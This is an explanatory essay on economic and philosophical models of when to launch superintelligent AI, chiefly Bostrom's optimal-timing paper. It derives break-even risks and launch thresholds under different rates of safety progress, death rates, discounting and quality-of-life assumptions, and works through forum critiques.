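# How much catastrophe risk to accept when launching superintelligent AI: what optimal-timing models imply

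## Risk at launch, break-even risk and the basic quantities

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers hope that such a system would cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Some, often the same ones, fear that it would kill everyone. Safety research may lower the danger, but it takes time, and people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that occur during the wait, to find the launch date with the best expected outcome. If the danger falls from year to year, the choice of date also determines how much risk remains at launch.

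The danger considered here is misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the basic models, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone at once because the system is misaligned. Launch is the single moment when the system goes into full use. Real deployment would probably be gradual and spread over many products and firms, but using a single date makes the trade-off easier to see.

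### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest treatment from the standpoint of people now alive. He wrote it partly to oppose proposals for a global ban on advanced AI, and partly to challenge several critics' comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom argues that humanity, unlike a roulette player, can't escape death by putting the gun down, because about 170,000 people die every day as things stand and everyone now alive will die within some decades. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Bypass surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack, which accumulates and grows over time. Whether and when to operate depends on how much longer and better the patient would live afterwards,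 and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

Launching is like having an operation in that refusing has a downside, but the comparison is weak in other ways. A failed launch kills people who never agreed to it and ends any chance of later generations, while a failed operation kills only one person, who consented.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out later generations, working from a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, which makes extinction far worse because it prevents all of them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, the book already said that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations,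 including the possibility that we live in a simulation, the moral status of digital minds, and infinite ethics. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. Answering critics online, he described it as one possible part of a more complex view, worth working out separately.

### The quantities in the models

The death rate is the yearly chance of dying, written m0 before launch and m1 after a successful launch. Bostrom holds each rate constant, and at a constant rate m the average survivor has 1/m years left. That is 40 years at a rate of 2.5% a year and roughly 1,400 years at 0.07%.

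The constant death rate is a simplification, since real death rates rise steeply with age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of some 8 billion people. At a constant 2.5%, some 200 million would die each year. This doesn't affect a choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the total expected years of life. But it matters for a delay of a year or two, because the constant rate roughly triples the number of deaths counted during the wait.

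Years of life also differ in quality. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is one year multiplied by a weight for its quality. Bostrom writes q0 for the weight before launch and q1 for the weight after it. If q1/q0 is 2, a year of life after a successful launch is worth two years before it. A discount rate, ρ, represents pure impatience by making later years count for less simply because they are later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The death rate already includes the chance of dying before the later years arrive, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

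Modellers compare courses of action by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility can equal the number of QALYs, or it can rise more slowly than that number, as it does for someone who would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling their remaining years and losing them all. The simplest model counts years directly, with no discount.

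### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between two options only. If nobody ever launches, people have on average 40 years left. If somebody launches today, everyone dies with probability x, and with probability 1 − x everyone can expect 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. This is the break-even risk, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. Put the other way round, the prize is 35 times as long as the life at stake, so a chance of success of 1 in 35 is enough.

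Both lifespans are rough figures rather than forecasts. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He gets the 1,400 years by assuming that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone at the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. He considers this conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. In the comments on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong, he conceded that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

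With death rates and quality weights in place of the two lifespans, never launching is worth q0/m0 expected QALYs and launching now is worth (1 − x) · q1/m1. Setting the two equal gives the general formula for the break-even risk:

x = 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Bostrom calculates the break-even risk for two lifespans and three quality ratios. In the less hopeful case, a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing is hard to treat.

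| Expected years left after a successful launch | Life equally good (q1/q0 = 1) | Twice as good (q1/q0 = 2) | Ten times as good (q1/q0 = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed lifespan. Several readers objected that 1,400 years was far too low and that a million would be as reasonable, but even an endless life would raise the break-even risk by only 2.9 percentage points. Assuming a shorter lifespan makes a much bigger difference. If success meant 200 more years of life, the break-even risk would be 80%, and if it meant 80 more years, it would be 50%. The bottom row applies to someone who thinks superintelligence would bring better medicine but no cure for ageing. In that case, a one-in-three chance of killing everyone cancels the gain, unless life also becomes much better.

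Progress in ordinary medicine would lower the break-even risk only slightly. If doctors doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80 without help from superintelligence, the break-even risk against 1,400 years would fall only to 94.3%. Bostrom agrees with his critics that such progress would be a reason to wait longer, because people would lose less by waiting. The break-even risk doesn't reflect this reason because it compares launching now with never launching.

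In the model, x is the probability that everyone dies, which is not quite the probability that the system is misaligned. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case the tolerable probability of misalignment would be higher still. The model also treats death, with a value of zero, as the worst outcome, which can make the break-even risk too high. One commenter on the forum objected that a launch could end in something worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the system. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the break-even risk would drop from 97.1% to 48.6%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are compared with extinction, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the 97.1% figure depends on leaving them out.

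### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

A forecast of catastrophe, often called P(doom), is someone's overall estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone. It includes guesses about when a launch will happen, who will carry it out and how careful they will be. The initial risk, p0, is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today. The two can differ widely. For example, a researcher who expects a decade of successful safety work might put the initial risk at 80% and the forecast at 10%. Confusingly, Bostrom writes P(doom) for the probability that a launch at a given time goes wrong.

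The break-even risk depends only on how long and how well people would live with a successful launch and without one. It gives no information about AI safety, and would be the same 97.1% whether engineers could make the system safe by next month or could never make it safe.

The risk at launch is the probability of catastrophe that remains on the model's optimal launch date. Like the break-even risk, it depends on the lifespans, but it also depends on the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction of the risk that further work removes each year. The risk at launch is the relevant number for deciding how much danger to accept, and it is usually much lower than the break-even risk.

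Even when a risk is below break-even, waiting for it to fall can be better. Suppose an operation carries a 30% chance of death today, and a better technique will cut this to 5% next year. The patient can expect to live 4 more years untreated and 20 if cured, so the break-even risk is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. The 30% risk is well below that, and operating today gives 0.7 × 20 = 14 expected years, against 4 without surgery. But waiting a year gives about 15.7 expected years. Assuming a constant death rate, the patient has a 78% chance of living through the year and then a 95% chance of surviving surgery. The combined chance is 74%, compared with 70% today, and the patient can also expect most of a year of ordinary life before the operation.

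If the patient is sicker and can expect to live only 2 years untreated, the chance of reaching next year's operation and surviving it falls to 58%, and surgery today is better. The answer changes because the risk of dying during a year's delay now outweighs the 25 points of surgical risk that the delay removes. The break-even risk also rises, to 90%, but that does not cause the change.

Bostrom's simplest timing model keeps the figures of 40 and 1,400 years and adds safety work that cuts the risk by a fixed share each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years and the remaining risk is about 3%. In both cases, launching immediately at 50% risk would still give 700 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. The best time to launch is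 when launching now and waiting slightly longer are equally good, and the level of risk at that point can be called the launch threshold.

The two numbers coincide only when safety work achieves nothing, because delay then adds no safety and the choice is between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's table for this model, the row without progress shows an immediate launch at an initial risk of 95% and no launch at 99%, and the break-even risk of 97.1% lies between them. The break-even risk is therefore the right guide only for someone who believes that further work won't make the launch any safer.

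In an earlier timing model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and expected selfish actors who value their own survival to accept more. Binder was estimating the best risk to accept, so the comparable figures in Bostrom's paper are those like the 19% and the 3%, not the 97%, which is a break-even risk.

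One commenter on the forum took Bostrom's model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, the commenter argued, the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, which almost anyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that, up to that level of risk, "launching superintelligence increases life expectancy under the given ...", not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people, and it treats the thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first. He added that there may be reasons to judge a deliberate lottery of killing differently from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same.

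The reply is correct about the model, and 97.1% is only the point at which an immediate launch stops raising life expectancy. The misreading is understandable, though. Bostrom's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The sentence in the abstract refers to his fuller models, in which the probability worth accepting depends mostly on the pace of safety work. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch and a moderate aversion to risk, the risk at launch never exceeds 22% if safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year, but it can reach 71% if safety work removes only a thousandth.

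## How the accepted risk follows from choosing a launch date

In Bostrom's simplest timing model, an imagined planner who acts for everyone now alive chooses how many years to wait before launch. The model leaves out discounting and differences in quality of life, so its only inputs are the two death rates, the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. Bostrom solves for the best waiting time, and the same equation gives the launch threshold.

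### Expected years of life for a given wait

Safety work removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50% and g is 10%, the risk is 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten. In continuous time, the risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The continuous rate r is close to the yearly fall g when progress is slow (r = 0.105 for g = 10%) and well above it when progress is fast (r = 0.693 for g = 50%).

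If launch comes after t years, a person alive today can expect to live this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p(t)) · (1/m1)

The first term is the expected number of ordinary years lived during the wait. It is zero for an immediate launch and approaches 1/m0, or 40 years, as the wait grows. The second term, for life after launch, is the chance of surviving the wait, e^(−m0·t), times the chance the launch succeeds, 1 − p(t), times the 1,400 years (1/m1) a survivor can then expect. A longer wait improves the odds of a successful launch but leaves fewer people alive to benefit from it.

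### When to stop waiting

The derivative of E(t) gives the value of waiting slightly longer:

E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) · [1 − m0 · (1 − p)/m1 + r · p/m1]

Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the ordinary life that people enjoy during the extra time. The middle term is the loss from deaths: a share m0 of people die per year of waiting, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of 1/m1 more years. The last term is the gain from safety work, which lowers the risk by r · p per year. The factor outside the brackets is always positive, so the best date comes when the brackets equal zero. Multiplying through by m1 gives

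m1 + r · p = m0 · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The expression in brackets is positive while the risk is above p*, so waiting helps, and turns negative once the risk falls below p*, so any further delay makes things worse. The planner should therefore stop waiting when the loss from another month of ordinary deaths equals the gain from improved safety plus the small benefit of another month of ordinary life. According to Bostrom, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* has a similar stopping point, with the background risk of human extinction in place of the individual death rate.

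### A worked case

If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with m0 = 0.025, m1 = 1/1,400 and r = 0.105, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

| Wait (years) | Share of people now alive who survive the wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 29.5% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 18.6% | 910 |
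| 15 | 69% | 10.3% | 876 |
| 20 | 61% | 6.1% | 813 |
| 30 | 47% | 2.1% | 668 |

At the start, delaying launch by a month takes about 1.5 expected years of life from the average person, through the chance of dying before launch, but the extra safety adds about 6.1. After 9.4 years, the loss and gain balance. In the next month, about one person in 480 would die, each losing an 81% chance of 1,400 years of life, an average loss of 2.37 years per person. Safety work during that month would cut the catastrophe risk by 0.16 percentage points, adding 2.29 expected years per person, and the month of ordinary life would add the remaining 0.08.

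Waiting 30 years, until the risk is only 2%, gives a slightly worse result than launching immediately at 50%, because more than half of the people now alive would have died first. The curve is also very flat near its peak. Launching after 5 years, at a risk of nearly 30%, and launching after 15, at about 10%, both come within 4% of the best result. The model therefore gives good reasons against launching at 50% or waiting for 2%, but only weak reasons for preferring 18.6% to 10%. Anyone with even a modest reason for caution that the model omits could choose 10% and lose few expected years.

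One commenter on Bostrom's forum post objected to a similar case, in which the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 5% a year. The model's optimal launch date then comes when the risk is 32%, which gives 774 expected years of life. The commenter asked why people should not wait a few more decades until the risk is close to zero, mainly because of the value of future generations, which this calculation leaves out. On the model's assumptions, waiting 40 years would lower the risk to about 6%, but 63% of people now alive would die before launch and the expected years of life would fall to 507.

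### What the threshold depends on

The initial risk p0 does not appear in the formula for p*. It determines only how long the planner waits. If risk falls by 10% a year, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% should wait 9.4 years and someone who puts it at 99% should wait 15.9 years, but both should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. This is because the gains and losses from waiting another month depend on the current risk, not the initial risk. If the initial risk is already below p*, the planner launches immediately at that risk. As long as safety work makes some progress, the risk at launch is therefore the smaller of p0 and p*.

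Another commenter asked whether a model that recommends a three-year wait today would recommend another three years when someone runs it again next year, and so on forever. If safety work has gone as expected, the second run starts from a lower risk and recommends a two-year wait. If the risk has not fallen, the model recommends three years again, provided the planner still expects progress at the old rate. If progress repeatedly falls short, the planner has reason to expect a slower rate, which raises the threshold and may bring the launch forward.

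The rate of progress affects both the threshold and the wait:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold p* | Wait if initial risk is 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
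| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

One of these waits differs from the published figure. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years, the same as its entry for an initial risk of 80%. A commenter who recoded the model pointed this out. The other 48 entries match the formula, so this is probably a copying mistake, and it doesn't affect the threshold.

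Faster safety progress lowers the accepted risk because each month of waiting removes more danger. Suppose the risk today is 15%. If it falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch immediately. If it halves every year, 15% is far above the threshold for launching, and the planner should wait about two years.

The threshold p* always equals the break-even risk, 1 − m1/m0, multiplied by m0/(m0 + r). This second factor is 0.19 when the risk falls by 10% a year. As progress slows to zero, it rises to 1, and p* rises to the break-even risk of 97.1%. The assumed length of life after launch affects only the break-even risk. Replacing 1,400 years with an endless life would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the threshold would be 6.4%.

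### Why very fast and very slow progress both mean short waits

The waiting time is the time that the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0/p*)

When progress is fast, the threshold is low but the risk reaches it quickly. Slower progress raises the threshold, possibly above the initial risk, in which case waiting isn't worthwhile. For an initial risk of 50%, the planner launches immediately if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. The wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% to 8% a year, and it shortens as progress speeds up further.

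A short wait can therefore lead to a launch at either low or high risk. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the planner launches after 1.7 years at a risk of 1%, but if it falls by only 1% a year, the planner launches today at a risk of 50%. Bostrom's observation that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years is correct for most of the cases in the table, but readers can't infer from it whether the launch would be safe.

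The pattern does not hold when the initial risk is above 97.1%. Slow progress then means a long wait, because launching immediately is worse than never launching. At an initial risk of 99%, the wait is 58 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, and it grows without limit as progress approaches zero.

### A more realistic death rate

The constant death rate of 2.5% roughly triples the deaths counted during a short wait. This also makes the threshold too high, because the threshold compares the harm and benefit of a short further delay. With the actual rate of about 0.8% a year, and still assuming that everyone who survives to a successful launch can expect 1,400 years of life, the threshold drops from 18.6% to about 6% when the risk falls by 10% a year, and from 3.4% to 1% when the risk halves every year.

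These lower thresholds hold for a launch in the near future. The threshold will rise as people now alive grow older and their death rate increases. For a launch one or two decades away, with the risk falling by 10% a year, it would be between 6% and 18.6%. Most of the model's recommended waits are a few years, so the lower thresholds are a large correction, and they favour waiting longer.

### If safety work cannot remove all the risk

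A steady proportional decline means that cutting the risk from 2% to 1% takes as long as cutting it from 80% to 40%, and that enough work can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. Both assumptions are doubtful, because researchers may solve the easy problems first, a possibility that Bostrom's later models allow for, and some faults may not show up until the system is in full use.

Suppose that part of the risk, f, never goes away, and that safety work reduces only the rest. The same derivation then gives

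p* = (m0 − m1 + r · f) / (m0 + r)

If f, the risk that research can't remove, is 10% rather than zero, and the removable part falls by 10% a year, the threshold rises from 18.6% to 26.7%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait shortens from 9.4 to 8.3 years, because there is less to gain by waiting. The threshold changes most when progress is fast. If the removable part halves every year, the threshold rises from 3.4% to 13%, and even if that part falls by 90% a year, the threshold is just under 11%. The very low thresholds that come with fast progress therefore depend on the assumption that research can eventually remove nearly all the risk.

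### If nobody knows the rate of progress

Everything so far treats r as known. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Treating this as a yearly fall of 64% in Bostrom's model would give a launch threshold of about 2.3%.

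The 0.36 is based on a forecasting group's judgement, not a measurement. Gan chose the rate of safety progress to match the AI Futures Project's view that a strict regime of outside risk assessment and government limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can happen at any point while AI systems advance from automating programming to surpassing human experts, whereas in Bostrom's all the danger comes at launch. A slower advance gives researchers more time to learn but also exposes people to dangerous systems for longer, so slowing down cannot reduce the risk if researchers learn nothing in the extra time.

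In Bostrom's model, underestimating r, the share of the risk that safety work removes each year, can lose far more expected years than overestimating it. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and the planner thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. If r is 1%, launching immediately is best and gives 700 expected years, but waiting 3.9 years loses only 37 of them. If r is 50%, waiting 3.9 years gives 1,231 expected years, and launching immediately loses 531 of them. The best single launch date is therefore 3.5 years from now, close to the 3.9 years that would be best if the planner were certain that r was 50%. A planner who could observe whether the risk was falling and change the date accordingly would do better.

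Uncertainty is much more dangerous for a planner who commits to a level of risk than for one who commits to a date. Suppose regulators expect the risk to halve every year and forbid any launch until it has dropped from 50% to 3.4%. If it instead falls by 1% a year, the ban will last nearly 270 years. People alive today could then expect to live about 42 more years, hardly longer than if nobody ever launched.

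Gan finds a similar conflict between limits on danger and limits on delay. In one scenario, a regulator promises to keep the hazard at roughly 1% a month or less and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. To keep the first promise, safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, and with all computing power devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the two promises.

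## Discounting and the quality of later life

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that every year of life is equally valuable, whether it comes next year or in a thousand years, and whether people spend it in today's world or in one transformed by superintelligence. Bostrom relaxes both parts of this assumption by adding a discount rate, ρ, usually 3% a year, and quality weights, q0 and q1, for life before and after launch. When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, either change alone moves the launch threshold by less than four percentage points, but the two together can nearly double it.

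### Impatience and the fear of dying

The parameter ρ represents impatience, which economists call pure time preference. The fear of not living to enjoy a later benefit is a separate motive, which the death rates already cover. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe a selfish person with no pure time preference, who faces a yearly chance m of dying and a yearly chance λ that humanity goes extinct. This person weights the enjoyments of year t by (1 − m)^t · (1 − λ)^t, which is ordinary exponential discounting at a rate close to m + λ. Someone who saw only the person's choices could therefore mistake the fear of death for impatience.

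Counting mortality twice would especially distort a launch model, because a successful launch lowers the death rate but leaves ρ unchanged. Suppose a planner has no time preference but mistakenly sets ρ to the present death rate of 2.5%. The model would then keep discounting the years after launch by 2.5% annually for a risk of death that had almost disappeared. A life expectancy of 1,400 years would count as only 39 years, and the break-even risk would drop from 97% to 49%.

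### The general threshold

With discounting and quality weights, the best launch date comes when

r · p + (m1 + ρ) · q0/q1 = (m0 + ρ) · (1 − p)

Each term is a yearly gain or loss, expressed as a share of the value of a successful launch. The left side has the two gains from waiting, which are the added safety and the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. The right side has the losses, from deaths and from receiving the benefits later. Solving for p gives a simplified form of the threshold in Bostrom's appendix:

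p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (m1 + ρ) · q0/q1] / (m0 + ρ + r)

Bostrom's tables for this model list waiting times rather than risks, so the thresholds below are arithmetic from the formula.

| Discount rate | Life after launch | p* if risk falls by 10% a year | p* if risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | as good as today | 18.6% | 3.4% |
| 3% | as good as today | 15.1% | 3.2% |
| 3% | twice as good | 24.7% | 5.3% |
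| 3% | ten times as good | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| 3% | infinitely good | 34.3% | 7.4% |

Without discounting, the quality of life after launch hardly affects the threshold. Even an infinitely good life would raise it only to 19.2%, the same as an endless life would. A 3% discount rate shrinks the 1,400 years after launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years at stake to about 18. The years after launch are then worth less than twice the years at stake, instead of 35 times as much, so their quality makes a real difference.

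### Why an infinite prize does not justify every risk

As q1 grows, q0/q1 shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches

(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

The planner can delay the launch by a year and have a better chance of gaining the same benefits. Larger benefits increase the loss from delay and the loss from failure in the same proportion, so their size does not affect the best time to launch. If the only alternative were never to launch, infinitely valuable benefits would justify almost any risk.

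*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds the same structure in decisions from animal behaviour to retirement. Its rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes any danger of not being able to collect the reward, so here it is m0 + ρ, or 5.5% a year. During the wait, the chance of success grows at a yearly rate of r · p/(1 − p), which does not depend on how good the prize is. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a planner facing a 50% risk sees the chance of success grow by 10.5% a year, and should wait. At a 20% risk it grows by only 2.6% a year, and the planner should launch. The two rates are equal at a risk of 34.3%.

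For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's tables give a wait of 11.3 years if life after launch is as good as life today, 6.7 years if it is twice as good and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. The formula still gives a wait of 3.6 years if life after launch is infinitely good. Binder's threshold, which treats humanity's whole future as what is at stake, has the same form as this limit.

The limit gives little protection when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold for an infinitely good life is about 85%.

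### When impatience favours an earlier launch

A 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% if life after launch is as good as it is today. If life is twice as good after launch, the same rate raises the threshold from 18.9% to 24.7%. Bostrom's explanation is that impatience makes people give less weight to the distant future, but also makes them less willing to put off a better life.

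Discounting adds ρ · (1 − p) to the losses from waiting and ρ · q0/q1 to the gains. It therefore favours launching when (1 − p) · q1, the expected quality of life just after launch with death counted as zero, is higher than q0, the quality of life now, and waiting when it is lower. An impatient planner cares most about the next few years, and a launch that doesn't improve those years still puts them at risk.

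The threshold can also be written as a weighted average:

p* = (1 − w) · (threshold without discounting) + w · (1 − q0/q1), where w = ρ/(m0 + ρ + r)

A higher discount rate moves the threshold towards 1 − q0/q1, which is 50% if life after launch is twice as good and zero if it is no better. Discounting raises the accepted risk if 1 − q0/q1 is above the undiscounted threshold, (m0 − m1 · q0/q1)/(m0 + r). This condition rearranges to

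q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

The critical quality ratio is about 1.04 if safety work cuts the risk by half each year, 1.23 if it cuts it by 10%, and 3.4 if it cuts it by 1%. The ratio does not depend on the discount rate. It is higher when safety progress is slow because the planner is already accepting a high risk, so life after launch must be much better for the gamble to improve the next few years.

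The waits Bostrom's tables give for a life twice as good agree with this. A ratio of 2 is above 1.23 but below 3.4, so a higher discount rate should shorten the wait when progress is 10% a year and lengthen it when progress is 1%. The first row below is calculated from the formula, and the others are Bostrom's figures.

| Discount rate | Initial risk 50%, falling by 10% a year | Initial risk 80%, falling by 1% a year |
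|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2 years | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

Impatience accounts for more of the accepted risk if the model uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year. For a launch soon, with life twice as good afterwards and the risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold would be 6.7% without discounting and 15.8% with a 3% discount rate. More than half of that 15.8% would come from wanting a better life sooner, and the rest from the deaths that a delay would allow. The surgery comparison supports only the 6.7% threshold, because it rests on the danger of dying while waiting. Someone who doubts that impatience can justify risking everyone's life has a reason to prefer that threshold.

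### The break-even risk under discounting

Discounting always lowers the break-even risk, whatever the quality ratio. The formula becomes

x = 1 − (q0/q1) · (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ)

If life after launch is as good as life before it, a 3% discount rate cuts the break-even risk from 97.1% to about 44%, and a 5% rate cuts it to 32%. If life after launch is twice as good, the 3% rate cuts the break-even risk from 98.6% to 72%, even though the same rate raises the launch threshold when progress is 10% a year. The 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

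Bostrom's table for a 3% discount rate and equal quality of life gives some very long waits when the initial risk is above break-even and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about 1,800 of today's 8 billion people would still be alive at launch. In reality none would be, so for people now alive, waiting that long is the same as never launching.

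Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This holds when safety work removes at least a tenth of the risk each year. But if it removes only a hundredth and the risk starts at 50%, his medium discount rate of 3% changes the optimal choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

### Whether to discount for time at all

The simplest argument against pure time preference is that a year of life is not better just because it comes sooner. A person who gives up ten good years later for nine equally good years sooner ends up with less. Tannira and Bettencourt similarly argue that when rewards grow with time, people do well to discount less if their discounting is psychological. They also argue that much apparent impatience is a rational response to danger and uncertainty. If so, the part of it that belongs in ρ may be small.

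However, people do discount the future, and a planner acting on their behalf may have to respect that. Experiments that measure impatience are a poor guide to how much they discount. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' average discount rate was about 33% a year, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. The experimental estimates are very uncertain and vary with the setting. In one study, people were more patient when surrounded by natural landscapes than by urban ones, a difference that seems irrelevant to how much extinction risk is acceptable.

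Many philosophical objections to discounting concern future generations. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue that a life lived then is worth as much as one lived now. *The discount rate is not zero* replies that future lives should count for somewhat less, but only because those people may never exist. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, similarly used a discount rate of 0.1% a year to represent the chance of extinction, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

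These arguments don't settle the question for Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive. In that model, ρ gives less weight to the same people's later years, so the objection to it is more about prudence than fairness. A defender could answer that it is reasonable to care less about oneself 800 years from now, because that person might share so few of one's present memories and aims. This would justify discounting for how much a person changes, but it gives no obvious reason to discount next year by 3%.

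Economists who advise on public projects mostly favour low rates of pure time preference. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to figures quoted in *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The three positive rates Bostrom tries, 1.5%, 3% and 5%, are all higher than the mean.

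Drupp and colleagues found that the experts' median full social discount rate was 2%, a figure more than three-quarters of them considered acceptable. That rate can also include a wealth effect, which gives less weight to extra income in the future because people will probably be richer. Using it for ρ would be a mistake, because the launch model discounts years of life, not income, and accounts for the quality of those years separately.

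The next table applies these rates to the case where the risk falls by 10% a year. The percentages in its last three columns are calculated from the formulas.

| ρ | Where the rate comes from | p*, life equally good | p*, life twice as good | Break-even risk, life equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | experts' most common answer | 18.6% | 18.9% | 97.1% |
| 0.5% | experts' median | 17.9% | 20.1% | 81.0% |
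| 1.1% | experts' mean | 17.2% | 21.3% | 67.5% |
| 3% | Bostrom's medium rate | 15.1% | 24.7% | 44.2% |
| 5% | macroeconomic models | 13.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |
| 33% | average in experiments | 5.3% | 41.2% | 6.8% |

Within the experts' range, from zero to 1.1%, the launch threshold moves by less than three percentage points. Toby Ord's *Robust longterm comparisons* describes evaluations of long-term effects as usually extremely sensitive to pure time preference. The launch threshold is less sensitive because the planner compares launching now with launching a little later, and both options lead to nearly the same later centuries. The break-even risk compares those centuries with a single ordinary lifetime, so it falls by 30 percentage points over the same range.

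A constant rate also doesn't capture hyperbolic discounting, the pattern in which people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water, and whose reluctance would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute. A planner who discounted this way could set a launch date, postpone the launch when the date arrived, and do the same at every later date. Bostrom thinks that competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing.

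### Rating a life that nobody has lived

Choosing the quality ratio is harder because nobody has experienced life after superintelligence. Health researchers often estimate quality weights by asking patients how much of their remaining life they would give up for better health. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later would give up even less time.

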